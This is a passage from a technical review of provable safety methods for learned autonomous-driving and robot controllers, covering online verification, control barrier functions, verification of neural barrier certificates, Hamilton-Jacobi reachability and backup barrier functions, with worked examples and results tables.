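The guarantee covers only collisions that the automated car causes. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines a car as legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff argue that absolute safety is impossible because another driver can always hit the car from behind. They add that no collisions would happen if every road user were legally safe.

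Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and needs a safe gap of 26.2 m, but another vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead at 25 m/s. If the other driver holds a steady speed, the automated car can slow to match it with almost 7 m to spare. If the other driver brakes fully at once, the vehicles collide. Pek and Althoff would not hold the automated car accountable, because the other driver broke the rules by cutting in.

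About 14% of the runs that got under way ended in a collision attributed to others (11.51% of all runs). This rate is a poor guide to real roads, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the automated car. If random actions make the car slow down, the recorded vehicle behind it keeps going, whereas most real drivers would brake. The recordings may also make driving look easier than it is, because the recorded drivers were responding to the original vehicle and do not move into gaps that the automated car opens.

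For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the attribution is fair. Checking this would require simulated drivers who obey the rules and respond to the car. Any collision with them would indicate an error in the planner or its assumptions.

When a driver breaks a rule, the program drops that rule from its prediction. The predicted occupancy then grows, which can also leave the optimiser without a solution. In that case, the car follows its previous plan. If it reaches the end of that plan without finding a new one, an emergency planner takes over. In the tests, this planner either brakes or accelerates fully, depending on whether the safe distance is violated.

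The proof covers braking, because the old plan ends with the car aligned with its lane and far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop without hitting it. This safe-distance argument does not cover full acceleration. Wang and Althoff chose this emergency planner for its simplicity, but a version that only braked would stay closer to the proof. The emergency planner matters even when everyone obeys the traffic rules, because the straight-line cut removes some safe endings and the optimiser can fail as a result.

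Another possible response is to spend less time in places where a rule-breaker could do harm. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* marks the point of no return and the point of guaranteed arrival on a planned trajectory. Between them, the car has no guarantee of safety if another driver breaks the assumptions. During overtaking, for example, this could be the stretch where the car can no longer drop back but has not yet finished passing. The method shortens such stretches before the car sets off.

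### From highways to city streets

Wang and Althoff write that their method handles arbitrary traffic situations, but they tested the complete planner only on recordings of highways with two or three lanes and no intersections or pedestrian crossings. The prediction and the optimisation do not depend on the road type, but the safe-distance set is designed for vehicles that follow one another in lanes. At an intersection, the planner also has to account for where the car may stop and who has priority. Krasowski warns that if the definition of safety is too loose there, a verifier may approve only trivial actions such as standing still.

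Parts of the method have worked in cities and on real vehicles, though without a learned planner. Pek and Althoff used invariably safe sets to check overtaking manoeuvres in a simulated urban scene with four other vehicles. *Using online verification* adds a safety layer to existing planners and demonstrates it in critical urban situations. Because this layer takes any intended trajectory as input, it could in principle check one from a neural network.

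Koschi and Althoff tested their prediction in two BMWs. In a car park, a planner that did not account for pedestrians produced plans for one car to drive at 2 m/s along a fixed path. The program added a braking manoeuvre to the end of each plan and checked whether the car would stop before it could touch a pedestrian. When a person stood in the way, no new plan passed the check, so the car completed its last safe plan and stopped. It drove on once the person had walked away.

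The other car made four 17 km trips on public roads. The prediction ran live, but Koschi and Althoff computed the car's trajectories afterwards because the authorities had not approved automated driving. They found safe trajectories in all but a few situations. In one of these, the program had no information about right of way, so it had to assume that an oncoming vehicle might cross the car's lane. The trips show that the prediction is fast enough and leaves the car room to drive in real traffic, but they do not test how other drivers would respond to the planned trajectories.

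### Planners since 2024

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2025) tested a planner in highway and urban simulations and in hardware experiments. The planner uses an optimiser, rather than a learned policy, to plan two continuous trajectories together, one for normal driving and one for emergencies. To avoid being too cautious, it learns the range of each nearby driver's accelerations. It encloses the accelerations it has recorded in the smallest possible ellipse and predicts only movements with accelerations inside that ellipse. If the driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the ellipse grows.

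This makes the car less cautious around calm drivers, but the prediction may not include hard braking until a driver has braked hard, so the car may be unprepared for the first emergency stop. Yang and colleagues point out that the initial data can include the worst case. But because each update only enlarges the ellipse, the car would then have to allow for the worst case from every driver from the start, and learning would bring no benefit.

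Other recent planners also accept weaker guarantees:

- Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR*, start from an RL trajectory, project it onto a reachable set and improve it with an optimiser. This resembles Wang and Althoff's approach, but the reachable set excludes only positions with a high estimated risk. The estimates come from a probabilistic prediction of other vehicles, and the tests cover only high-speed lane changes.
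- *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a learned function to estimate from which states the car can still avoid a collision. The estimate covers a finite horizon and matches the true safe set only approximately.
- *DualShield* (2026) combines a diffusion model, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise, with reachable sets computed in advance. These sets allow for the worst response of human drivers, but only over a fixed time.

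Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, aim for safety at all future times in urban traffic. They start with an existing driving policy π and distinguish two sets of states. From the feasible set, π itself stays safe for ever. From the recoverable set, π would eventually fail, but a different policy could bring the car back to the feasible set. The edited policy is

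π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s),

where δ is a learned correction and g is a switch. The switch is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set, so the car drives exactly as before wherever the original policy is safe.

If the sets were exact, the dynamics were deterministic and the correction always succeeded, this would keep the car safe forever from any state in either set, unless a disturbance pushed it out of both. In the implementation, neural networks estimate both sets. An estimation error could leave the switch off when the original policy is about to fail, and Guan and Li's theory does not cover such errors. In 1,708 simulated urban scenarios, the edited policy had 48% fewer safety incidents than the original.

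## What do control barrier functions prove, and can they be checked?

A predictive filter or shield checks whether an action is safe by searching or simulating. A control barrier function replaces this with an inequality that the action must satisfy. The function, h, takes the state as input and is non-negative on a safe set and negative at every failure state. The inequality limits how fast h may fall. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, traces the idea to Nagumo's 1942 work on invariant sets.

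### The barrier condition

Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes over time. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.

Suppose this holds at every moment. The quantity e^(γt)h then never decreases, because its rate of change is e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which is at least zero. It follows that

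h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so a system that starts with a positive h has a positive h for ever.

For the car facing the wall, take the margin from earlier, h = d − v²/(2 × 8). The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so ḣ = −v(1 + a/8). The barrier condition becomes

a ≤ 8(γh/v − 1).

At 30 m and 20 m/s, h is 5. With γ = 1, the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. At 25 m and the same speed, h is 0 and the car must brake at 8 m/s², its maximum. Full braking keeps h constant, so it satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set.

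A perfect filter would not step in at 30 m. The barrier filter starts braking earlier because it limits how fast the margin may shrink, and γ determines how much earlier. With γ = 1, the car may hold 20 m/s only if the wall is at least 45 m away. With γ = 10, that distance drops to 27 m, the same minimum as in the exact check for 0.1 s steps.

As with the rules in Kim and colleagues' shield, the designer must already know the stopping distance to write down this h.

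### The smallest correction

Many machines, including cars and drones, have equations of motion of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state and u the action. By the chain rule, ḣ is then ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, which is linear in u. In a given state, each barrier function therefore gives one linear inequality on the action. The filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² subject to Au ≤ b,

where u_RL is the agent's proposal and each row of A and b comes from one barrier. This is a quadratic program, like the ones in Wang and Althoff's planner, but it has only a few unknowns because it corrects one action instead of a whole trajectory. If the agent requests 2 m/s² at 30 m, the filter with γ = 1 returns −6.

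With a single barrier and no limits on the action, the solution has the same form as the correction in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer. Their layer monitored a signal such as the distance to a wall, whereas this h also accounts for the distance the car needs to stop.

### When the action does not appear

Suppose the designer chooses h = d, the distance. Then ḣ = −v, and the condition with γ = 1 is v ≤ d. This condition doesn't include the acceleration, so in any state either every action passes or none does. At 30 m and 20 m/s, even full throttle passes. If the car holds its speed, the condition first fails just inside 20 m, but the car needs 25 m to stop.

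The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears. It is two for h = d and one for the stopping-distance margin. High-order barrier functions handle the first case by adding a second barrier,

h₁ = ḣ + γh = γd − v,

and applying the barrier condition to h₁. With the same γ, this gives a ≤ γ²d − 2γv. The acceleration is back, but at 30 m and 20 m/s with γ = 1 the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², which it cannot do.

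A smaller γ avoids this. At the edge of the new safe set, where v = γd, the car must brake at γv. If its top speed is 20 m/s, γ can be at most 0.4, so the car must stay at least 50 m from the wall at that speed. This is safe, but it is twice the distance the car needs to stop.

### When no action is left

A function is a valid control barrier function only if every state in its safe set has an action within the actuators' limits that satisfies the condition. Suppose the brakes deliver 7.5 m/s² but h is calculated with 8. At 20 m/s and h = 0, the car loses at least 1.25 m of margin per second, even under full braking. The condition allows no loss there, so the quadratic program has no solution. Backup barrier functions address this problem by deriving the safe set from a fixed backup controller.

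Barriers that are each valid alone can also conflict. One may require a car to brake at 4 m/s² or more because of the vehicle ahead, while another allows at most 2 m/s² because of the vehicle behind. The intersection of two control-invariant sets need not be control-invariant, although their union is. A designer who combines barriers therefore has to prove that in every state the system can reach, some action satisfies all of them.

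### What happens between two samples

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a computer picks an action and applies it until the next update. Wang allows for this by approximating the next value of h as h + ḣΔt, where Δt is the time step. This value is non-negative if γ is at most 1/Δt. Wang acknowledges that the approximation treats ḣ as constant during the step and suggests reachability analysis for a more precise bound.

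The error can make the car crash. With steps of 0.1 s, this rule allows γ = 10. When the car is 27.5 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the barrier condition then allows an acceleration of 2 m/s², slightly above the exact limit of 1.95 m/s². One step later, the car is 25.49 m from the wall but needs 25.50 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s.

A slightly smaller γ prevents this collision but not all others. If the car is standing still at the wall, ḣ is 0 for every acceleration, so the filter allows full throttle for any γ. A continuous-time filter would react as soon as the car began to move, but a sampled filter reacts 0.1 s too late. A hard guarantee for a sampled controller therefore needs a bound on h over the whole step.

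### A barrier filter for highway driving

Wang built a barrier filter for a learned highway planner with two continuous actions, the car's acceleration and its rate of turning. The main barrier uses the safe distance from Pek and Althoff's invariably safe sets, with no reaction time and equal braking limits for both vehicles:

h = gap − (v² − v_lead²)/(2a_max).

The filter assumes the vehicle ahead may brake fully at any moment. Seven more barriers cover the vehicle behind, vehicles that merge illegally from either side, the lane or road edges on both sides, the speed limit and driving backwards. Another 16 inequalities approximate the limit of the tyres' grip.

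With so many constraints, the program sometimes has no solution, for example after another vehicle cuts in. The filter then replaces the safe-distance constraint for the vehicle behind with one that only rules out a collision. For barriers that are already violated, it also lowers γ by as little as possible, so that the car can return to the safe set over several steps instead of one. Wang observed that violated barriers caused every infeasible case.

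Wang trained and tested agents on 3,000 scenarios from recorded German highway traffic, and also tested them in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the car.

| Test | Agent | Collisions | Left the road | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Without filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.4% |
| Recorded traffic | With filter | 0% | 0% | 93.2% |
| Reacting traffic | Without filter | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.0% |
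| Reacting traffic | With filter | 0% | 0% | 68.8% |

The filter also prevented every accident during training. In SUMO, where other traffic reacts to the car, it still prevented all collisions, but the car reached its goal much less often.

Wang described the guarantee as legal safety for an infinite time horizon. A year later, Wang and Althoff listed the same filter as safe for one time step. The one-step claim fits the proof better. The safe-distance set is invariant on its own, but Wang did not prove that some action always satisfies all the constraints together, and the bound on γ relies on the approximation above. Wang also concedes that the assumed limit on other vehicles' sideways motion is not formally correct, although the filter uses it only for vehicles that merge illegally.

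### Stretching the filter over longer plans

Wang and Althoff also tested the barrier filter on longer plans by having it correct random actions over planning horizons from 0.04 s to 4 s. The inequalities in the quadratic program depend on the car's state, which is known only for the present step. For each later step, the researchers estimated the state with the vehicle model and solved the program again using that estimate.

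With the barrier filter, the share of runs in which the car caused a collision or left the road rose with the horizon. Their own planner had no such runs at any horizon. They attribute the difference to the predictions. The barrier filter assumes that vehicles ahead brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. In one example, this was adequate for 0.4 s, but after 1 s another car had legally changed lanes and was outside the predicted area, though still inside the set-based prediction.

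This comparison favours the newer method, because its inventors ran the test and used the filter in a way it was not designed for. Wang's filter corrects one action every 0.04 s, so a 4 s plan requires 100 corrections based on increasingly outdated information. Wang designed both methods, though, so a poor understanding of the older one is unlikely to explain the result. The test is good evidence against using this barrier filter to approve a 2 s trajectory, but it provides little evidence about how the filter performs when it runs at every step.

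### Learning the barrier function

For a car, h can be derived from elementary physics, but more complicated machines may have no known formula for it. Sum-of-squares programming can compute polynomial barriers, but it generally requires polynomial equations of motion. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as h. Training penalises the network when it gives a safe state a low value, gives an unsafe state a high value or violates the barrier condition at a sampled state.

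Such a network guarantees nothing until someone verifies it, because it may violate the condition between the samples. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) checked 24 networks and proved that seven were not valid barriers.

A safety filter needs a proof that every state in the safe set has a permitted action that satisfies the condition. Many checks instead fix the controller in advance and prove that this one controller keeps the system safe. Such a proof can certify a backup policy, but it does not show which other actions a learning agent may take.

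### Checking a network piece by piece

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, can handle free actions. Their program has to show that h is negative at every unsafe state, and that wherever h is non-negative,

∇h·f(x) + max over u of ∇h·g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0,

where α plays the role of γ and u ranges over the permitted actions. It cannot test infinitely many states one by one, so it divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, it does the following:

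1. It encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. For inputs from 0 to 1, for example, tanh(y) lies between 0.762y and 0.069 + 0.786y.
2. It passes these bounds through the network layer by layer. For a lower bound on the next layer, it uses the lower line where a weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a pair of linear functions of the state that enclose h over the whole simplex.
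3. It bounds the gradient of h in a similar way. The gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, so the program needs linear bounds on products. If p and q are at least p₀ and q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which gives pq ≥ p₀q + pq₀ − p₀q₀. This is called a McCormick relaxation.
4. It replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a proven bound on the error.
5. It combines everything into a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the barrier condition. A linear function has its minimum over a simplex at a corner, so non-negative values at the corners prove the condition for the whole simplex.

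If the result is inconclusive, the program cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and tries again, because smaller pieces give tighter bounds. For example, the two lines around tanh are up to 0.094 apart on the interval from 0 to 1, but at most 0.024 on either half. The program also uses the opposite bounds to search for counterexamples, and a single counterexample proves that the network is not a valid barrier.

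Vertovec and colleagues verified networks for six systems with two to four state variables, using a desktop computer with an old graphics card. Checking the largest network, which had hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 s. Checking two smaller networks took 1.7 s and 5.8 s, compared with 11 and 30 minutes for dReal, a solver that works with the nonlinear formulas directly. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined three million simplices. It was probably for a pole balanced on a cart, the only system with four state variables.

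Two of the six systems, the cart-pole and a two-dimensional example, had a free action, and the other four had no control input. The published formula for free actions appears to contain an error. A lower bound on the effect of a negative control value requires an upper bound on the number that multiplies it, but the formula uses the lower bound, so it can overstate how much the control helps. Both free-action systems allow negative values, so their results are proofs only if the code uses the correct bound.

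The check also covers only a bounded box of states and does not require h to be negative at the box's edges, so the system could leave the box while h is still positive and enter unchecked states. In the two-dimensional example, the second state variable changes at a rate of −x₂² + u₂, where u₂ is at most 0.5. At the lower edge, x₂ = −2, it falls at a rate of at least 3.5, so the system leaves the box whatever the controller does. An unlimited-time guarantee therefore needs an extra check that the safe set stays away from such edges, which the same linear bounds could provide.

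### Exact checks, sampled data and proof by training

A network with ReLU activations, which output the larger of 0 and their input, is exactly linear within each of many regions. Ren and colleagues use this to avoid approximating the network. If h = w·x + b in some region, they only need to check that w·f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h is zero in that region. They prove that the safe set is invariant if and only if this holds in every region that the set's boundary crosses. The program finds one such region by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe point, then follows the boundary from region to region.

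The number of regions makes the check difficult. Assuming that the published times are in seconds, checking a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons took 205 s for a system with two state variables. With six state variables, checking a network with two layers of only 12 neurons took more than eight hours. The controller was fixed in all these tests. For equations of motion that are not polynomial, the check relies on dReal, which may also return an inconclusive answer.

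Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, need no equations of motion, only recorded single steps of the system and a Lipschitz constant L. This constant limits how strongly the next state can depend on the present state and action. They place the sampled states at the corners of triangles and let an optimiser choose the barrier's value at each corner. In their notation, the barrier W is negative inside the safe set. At every corner x, with next state x⁺, it must satisfy

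W(x⁺) − γW(x) + bLc < 0,

where γ is a non-negative constant for each triangle, b limits the slope of W, and c is the size of the triangle. The term bLc is large enough to cover every state between the corners, so the condition holds throughout the triangle. States outside the sampled area count as unsafe, which closes the gap at the edges.

Strong and colleagues tested three systems with two state variables each. The action was free in one of them, a linear system, which they tested with 441 states and 21 actions per state. Its safe set came close to the largest possible one. Each round of optimisation took between 1 and 110 s, and the number of rounds ranged from 23 to 10,000.

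The guarantee depends on the constant L, and an estimate of L that is too low would void the proof. Strong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that L is known, because methods exist to estimate it from data. The extra term also rules out safe sets in which a system at the edge can at best move along it. The car's stopping-distance set is one of these, because full braking at h = 0 keeps h at exactly 0.

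Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine training and verification. Ordinary training measures errors at sampled states, but their program passes whole sets of states through the network as zonotopes. Their barrier B must be positive on the unsafe set, so one part of the training loss is

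max(0, ε − lower bound of B on the unsafe set),

where ε is a small positive number. Two similar terms ensure that B is at most zero on the starting states and that the system moves inwards wherever B is zero. Because the bounds cover every state in each set, a total loss of zero proves that the barrier is valid. If the loss stays above zero, the result is inconclusive.

The method succeeded with all ten random starting networks on each of 13 test systems. On a linear system with eight state variables it took 1.0 s on average, compared with 48 s for FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification. Systems with more state variables did not always take longer. One with nine took 1.1 s, while one with two variables and an exponential term took 19 s. The networks in the comparison of designs were tiny, with at most ten neurons per layer, and the designer had to choose a network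 design that suited the system. All 13 systems had a fixed controller, and the proof assumes that they stay within a given state space.

| Method | State variables | Network | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | Two or three hidden layers of 8 to 256 neurons | 1.7 s to 36 min | Free in two of six systems |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 to 6 | One or two hidden layers of 8 to 128 neurons | 4 s to 8.6 h, if published in seconds | Fixed controller |
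| Strong and colleagues | 2 | Piecewise linear function on triangles, equivalent to a ReLU network | 1 to 110 s per round | Free in one of three systems |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 2 to 9 | At most ten neurons per layer in the design comparison | 0.5 to 19 s on average, including training | Fixed controller |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems and computers differ and only some of the methods include training. None of these checks allows for random disturbances. Stochastic barrier certificates handle those by bounding the probability of failure.

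The results with free actions matter most for a learning agent, and they cover at most four state variables. Vertovec and colleagues prove their barriers for continuous time, so a filter that uses one would still need a bound on what happens between updates. The barriers of Strong and colleagues apply to discrete steps, which matches a controller that updates at fixed intervals, but a separate check would have to rule out failures within each step.

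## How far does the computation of safe regions scale?

Someone has to find a barrier function before anyone can check it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this search by computing the largest control-invariant set directly from the equations of motion, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Neural networks can handle more variables, but usually without a proof of safety. A third approach starts from a small set that is proven safe and enlarges it by simulation, which has worked with ten state variables.

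### A safety margin for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives each state x a value V(τ, x), which is the smallest safety margin the system will have in the next τ seconds under the best control and the worst-case disturbance. A function g, which is negative at every failure state, measures the margin.

For the car facing the wall, g is the distance d. The best controller brakes fully, so the car covers vτ − 4τ² metres in τ seconds, and

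V(τ) = d − vτ + 4τ²

until the car stops at τ = v/8. After that, V stays at d − v²/16, the stopping-distance margin from earlier. At 10 m and 20 m/s, V is 1 m for a horizon of half a second, −6 m for one second and −15 m for 2.5 seconds or more. The state looks safe only if the horizon is too short.

For most systems nobody can write down V, so a program solves an equation for it:

max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g} = 0, with V = g at τ = 0.

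H is the largest value of ∇V·f that the controller can achieve against the worst disturbance, where f is the state's rate of change. In every state, either V equals the current margin, because the worst moment is now, or V changes with the horizon at rate H. For the moving car, ∂V/∂τ and H are both −v + 8τ, so the formula above solves the equation.

The program stores V at the points of a grid and lengthens the horizon in small steps until the values stop changing. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) explains that the system eventually fails from states where the final value is negative, even under the best possible control. The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set. Schoellig and colleagues note that a filter can then use V like a barrier function, which takes little computation at run time.

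*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) notes that the long-horizon equation can have more than one solution, or discontinuous ones, and describes two remedies. The first adds a discount factor. The second computes the set of states that can reach a known control-invariant set without failing on the way. This set is also control-invariant, even if the horizon is finite.

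### What a grid costs

The memory needed is proportional to the product of the numbers of grid points along each axis, according to *Computation of Reachable Sets Based on Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation with Running Cost Function* (2021). With 100 points per axis and 8 bytes per value, this gives:

| State variables | Grid points | Memory for one copy of V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 MB |
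| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million TB |

The program also has to update every point at every step. Halving the number of points per axis cuts the memory for six variables to 125 GB, but makes the result less accurate. Some systems split into self-contained parts that a program can solve separately, but most do not.

Even a grid that fits into memory gives only an approximation of V. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that V has kinks, where numerical methods lose accuracy, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid must be. A hard guarantee therefore also needs a bound on the numerical error.

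V also depends on where the obstacles are, which is a problem for a robot in unfamiliar surroundings. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, considers V too computationally demanding to recompute for each new set of obstacles the robot observes.

### What neural networks gain and lose

DeepReach, a widely used method, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state and the horizon as inputs and outputs V. Training picks random states and horizons and adjusts the network until it nearly satisfies the equation at those points. Memory use then depends on the network's size instead of the number of grid points. Oh and colleagues list walking robots, robot arms and high-speed racing among the applications of learned safety values.

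DeepReach's weakness is that its learned value function only nearly satisfies the governing equation. If ∂V/∂τ − H is slightly positive where it should be zero, the learned value can lie above the true one, and an unsafe state may look safe. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so it doesn't favour the harmless errors that make the value too low.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, bias the errors towards caution in two ways. First, they define the learned value as

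V = g − τ × (a positive network output),

so it can never exceed the present margin. However poor the training, the network cannot label a failure state as safe. It could still do so for the car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which has not failed yet. Second, they train ∂V/∂τ − H to be at most −ε instead of zero, which leaves room for small errors.

They prove that an exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true value and at most ετ below it. A trained network only approximates the solution, so they add a correction. If ∂V/∂τ − H is at most δ everywhere, then every truly unsafe state has a learned value of at most δT, where T is the horizon. For the car, an error of 0.1 m/s over 5 seconds would require an extra margin of half a metre.

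The proof needs a δ that holds at every state and every horizon up to T, but testing covers only finitely many of them. Givens and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound only a probabilistic estimate. The correction also grows with T, so proving safety for unlimited time requires a separate argument that the true value stops changing by some finite time. For a car with a top speed of 40 m/s, the value stops changing after 5 seconds, but for a complicated robot, someone would have to prove that it stops.

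Givens and colleagues tested systems with up to 13 state variables over a short, fixed horizon. In every setting, their method had the lowest collision rate of the three they compared. This is useful evidence, but not a guarantee of safety.

Another way to handle the errors is to estimate a correction from test runs. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to find a corrected set in which at most a chosen share of states is unsafe, with a chosen confidence. This limits the risk for a state picked at random, but a learning agent may seek out the unsafe states if they offer high rewards.

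Solanki and colleagues recover a proof by checking the network against the equation with dReal, the solver for nonlinear formulas mentioned earlier. dReal searches for any state where the error exceeds a given limit. If it finds one, training continues with extra samples nearby. If it proves there is none, the true value lies within a known distance of the learned one. Their published case study has only two state variables, position and speed. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) criticises this kind of training because sparse counterexamples provide information about only small parts of the state space.

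### Enlarging a small safe set by simulation

Backup barrier functions avoid computing V. Like model predictive shielding, they use a small control-invariant set with its own controller, here called the base set, and a backup policy meant to bring the system there from other states. The enlarged set contains every state from which the backup policy brings the system into the base set within T seconds without a failure.

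As with plans of limited length, this set is control-invariant because the rest of the route still leads safely to the base set while the system follows the backup policy.

The argument does not depend on how good the backup policy is, but a weaker policy gives a smaller set. If the base set for the car is standing still in front of the wall, a backup policy that brakes at 8 m/s² gives the set d ≥ v²/16, as long as the car can stop within T seconds. One that brakes at 4 m/s² gives d ≥ v²/8, so at 20 m/s the car must keep 50 m away instead of 25 m. A policy that never brakes adds no moving states. As in model predictive shielding, the filter relies only on recoveries it has simulated, so the backup policy can be an unverified neural network.

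Shielding only accepts or rejects the agent's action, whereas a backup barrier function calculates which actions are allowed. Let z be the state that the backup policy would reach after t′ seconds. The filter computes a matrix Ψ, which describes how z shifts when the present state shifts slightly, and requires

∇h(z)·[Ψ(f + gu) − f_b(z)] + αh(z) ≥ 0

for every t′ from 0 to T. Here h is the safety margin, f + gu is the present rate of change under action u, f_b is the rate of change under the backup policy, and α is a positive constant. A similar inequality keeps the end of the simulated route in the base set. All these inequalities are linear in u.

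For the car with full braking as its backup, the condition becomes

a ≤ −8 + α(d − vt′ + 4t′²)/t′

for times up to the moment the simulated car stops. At 30 m and 20 m/s with α = 1, the strictest limit comes from t′ = 2.5 s and is −6 m/s². The barrier based on the stopping distance gave the same answer, but this time the designer supplied only the distance to the wall and a braking policy. The simulation worked out the stopping distance.

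The filter also always has a permitted action. If u is the backup policy's own action, the bracket's contribution is not negative, and the inequality holds wherever the simulated route is safe. The backup policy respects the actuator limits, so the machine can carry out this action. Hand-written barriers can leave the filter with no solution, as the car with weaker brakes showed.

### Learning the backup policy

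Engineers usually write the backup policy by hand, and the resulting set is often small. Yun and colleagues instead train the policy with RL, in the first of two training phases.

The computation starts with a base set, which is an ellipsoid around an equilibrium state. The equilibrium is driving along the middle of the lane at 5 m/s for the lane-keeping vehicle and hovering at a height of 2 m for the quadrotor. A linear feedback controller pulls the system back towards the equilibrium. A small enough ellipsoid provably meets three conditions: it contains no failures, the controller stays within the actuator limits, and the system never leaves the ellipsoid.

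The vehicle's ellipsoid extends 0.21 m to either side, compared with a limit of 1.8 m. Yun and colleagues report checking the first two conditions for their ellipsoids, but not the third. A complete proof for these experiments would need that check, because the theorem guarantees only that a small enough ellipsoid exists.

The backup policy learns from a score, which is βᴺ if it safely reaches the base set after N steps and zero if it fails or never arrives. β is between 0 and 1. With the vehicle's β of 0.92, arriving after 10 steps scores 0.43 and arriving after 20 steps scores 0.19, so the policy learns to recover quickly.

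With a one-second backup horizon, the learned policy could recover the vehicle from 33% of the states in the test region, compared with 23% for a hand-designed controller. Some of the remaining states may be unrecoverable under any policy. For the quadrotor, with two seconds to recover, the share rose from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% for states just below the ceiling.

A separate test measured how close the method comes to the largest possible safe set. Yun and colleagues trained another backup policy for the vehicle, with a three-second horizon, and computed the Hamilton-Jacobi solution on a grid. At a speed of 5 m/s, the enlarged set contained 98.18% of the grid points that the Hamilton-Jacobi method rated safe. This comparison covers only one speed on a system with three state variables, and there is no such comparison for the quadrotor.

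### A safety layer inside the policy

In the second phase, Yun and colleagues freeze the backup policy and train the policy that performs the task. Its last layer, the safety filter, takes the network's proposed action and returns the closest action that satisfies all the inequalities. For the quadrotor, this is a quadratic program with four unknowns and 110 inequalities.

The layer is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the proposed action would alter the action taken. The network can then learn which proposals earn reward after filtering. As with other safety filters, the proof does not depend on the network.

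The experiments confirm that the safety comes from the layer. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a trained quadrotor policy, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes, by about half a metre on average. When they added the layer to a policy trained without any safety measures, all 1,000 episodes were safe.

The comparison with penalties and constrained training also included other methods that aim for provable safety. Each row below covers 10,000 episodes per task.

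| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Yun and colleagues, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

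The barrier function kept the vehicle safe, but the vehicle's error of 1.75 m was hardly better than the 1.77 m for staying in the middle of the lane. On the quadrotor, the barrier's condition involved only the thrust, so the filter couldn't use the drone's ability to tilt. Yun and colleagues clipped the filtered action to the actuator limits, which the original method ignores. Clipping can break the barrier condition, so the 100% in this row was measured in tests and isn't guaranteed by a proof.

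Model predictive shielding was unsafe in 2.2% of episodes, which is surprising because Bastani proved that the method is safe for a known deterministic system. Yun and colleagues blame chattering, in which the shield switches rapidly between the learned policy and the backup policy. But the proof holds however often the shield switches, so one of its assumptions must have failed. One possible cause is the choice of starting states. Every method was tested from states where Yun and colleagues' backup policy could recover, but the shield's own recovery policy may not have been able to recover from some of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether shielding is less safe in principle.

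The vehicle's speed was less accurate with the learned backup (an error of 0.80 m/s) than with the hand-designed one (0.43 m/s). This was a sensible trade-off because the reward gave much more weight to sideways position.

A decision for the quadrotor, including the simulation of the backup policy, took 0.62 ms on a data-centre graphics card. The controller updates every 20 ms, which leaves a wide margin even for a slower onboard computer. The first training phase took 40 minutes and the second nearly 13 hours.

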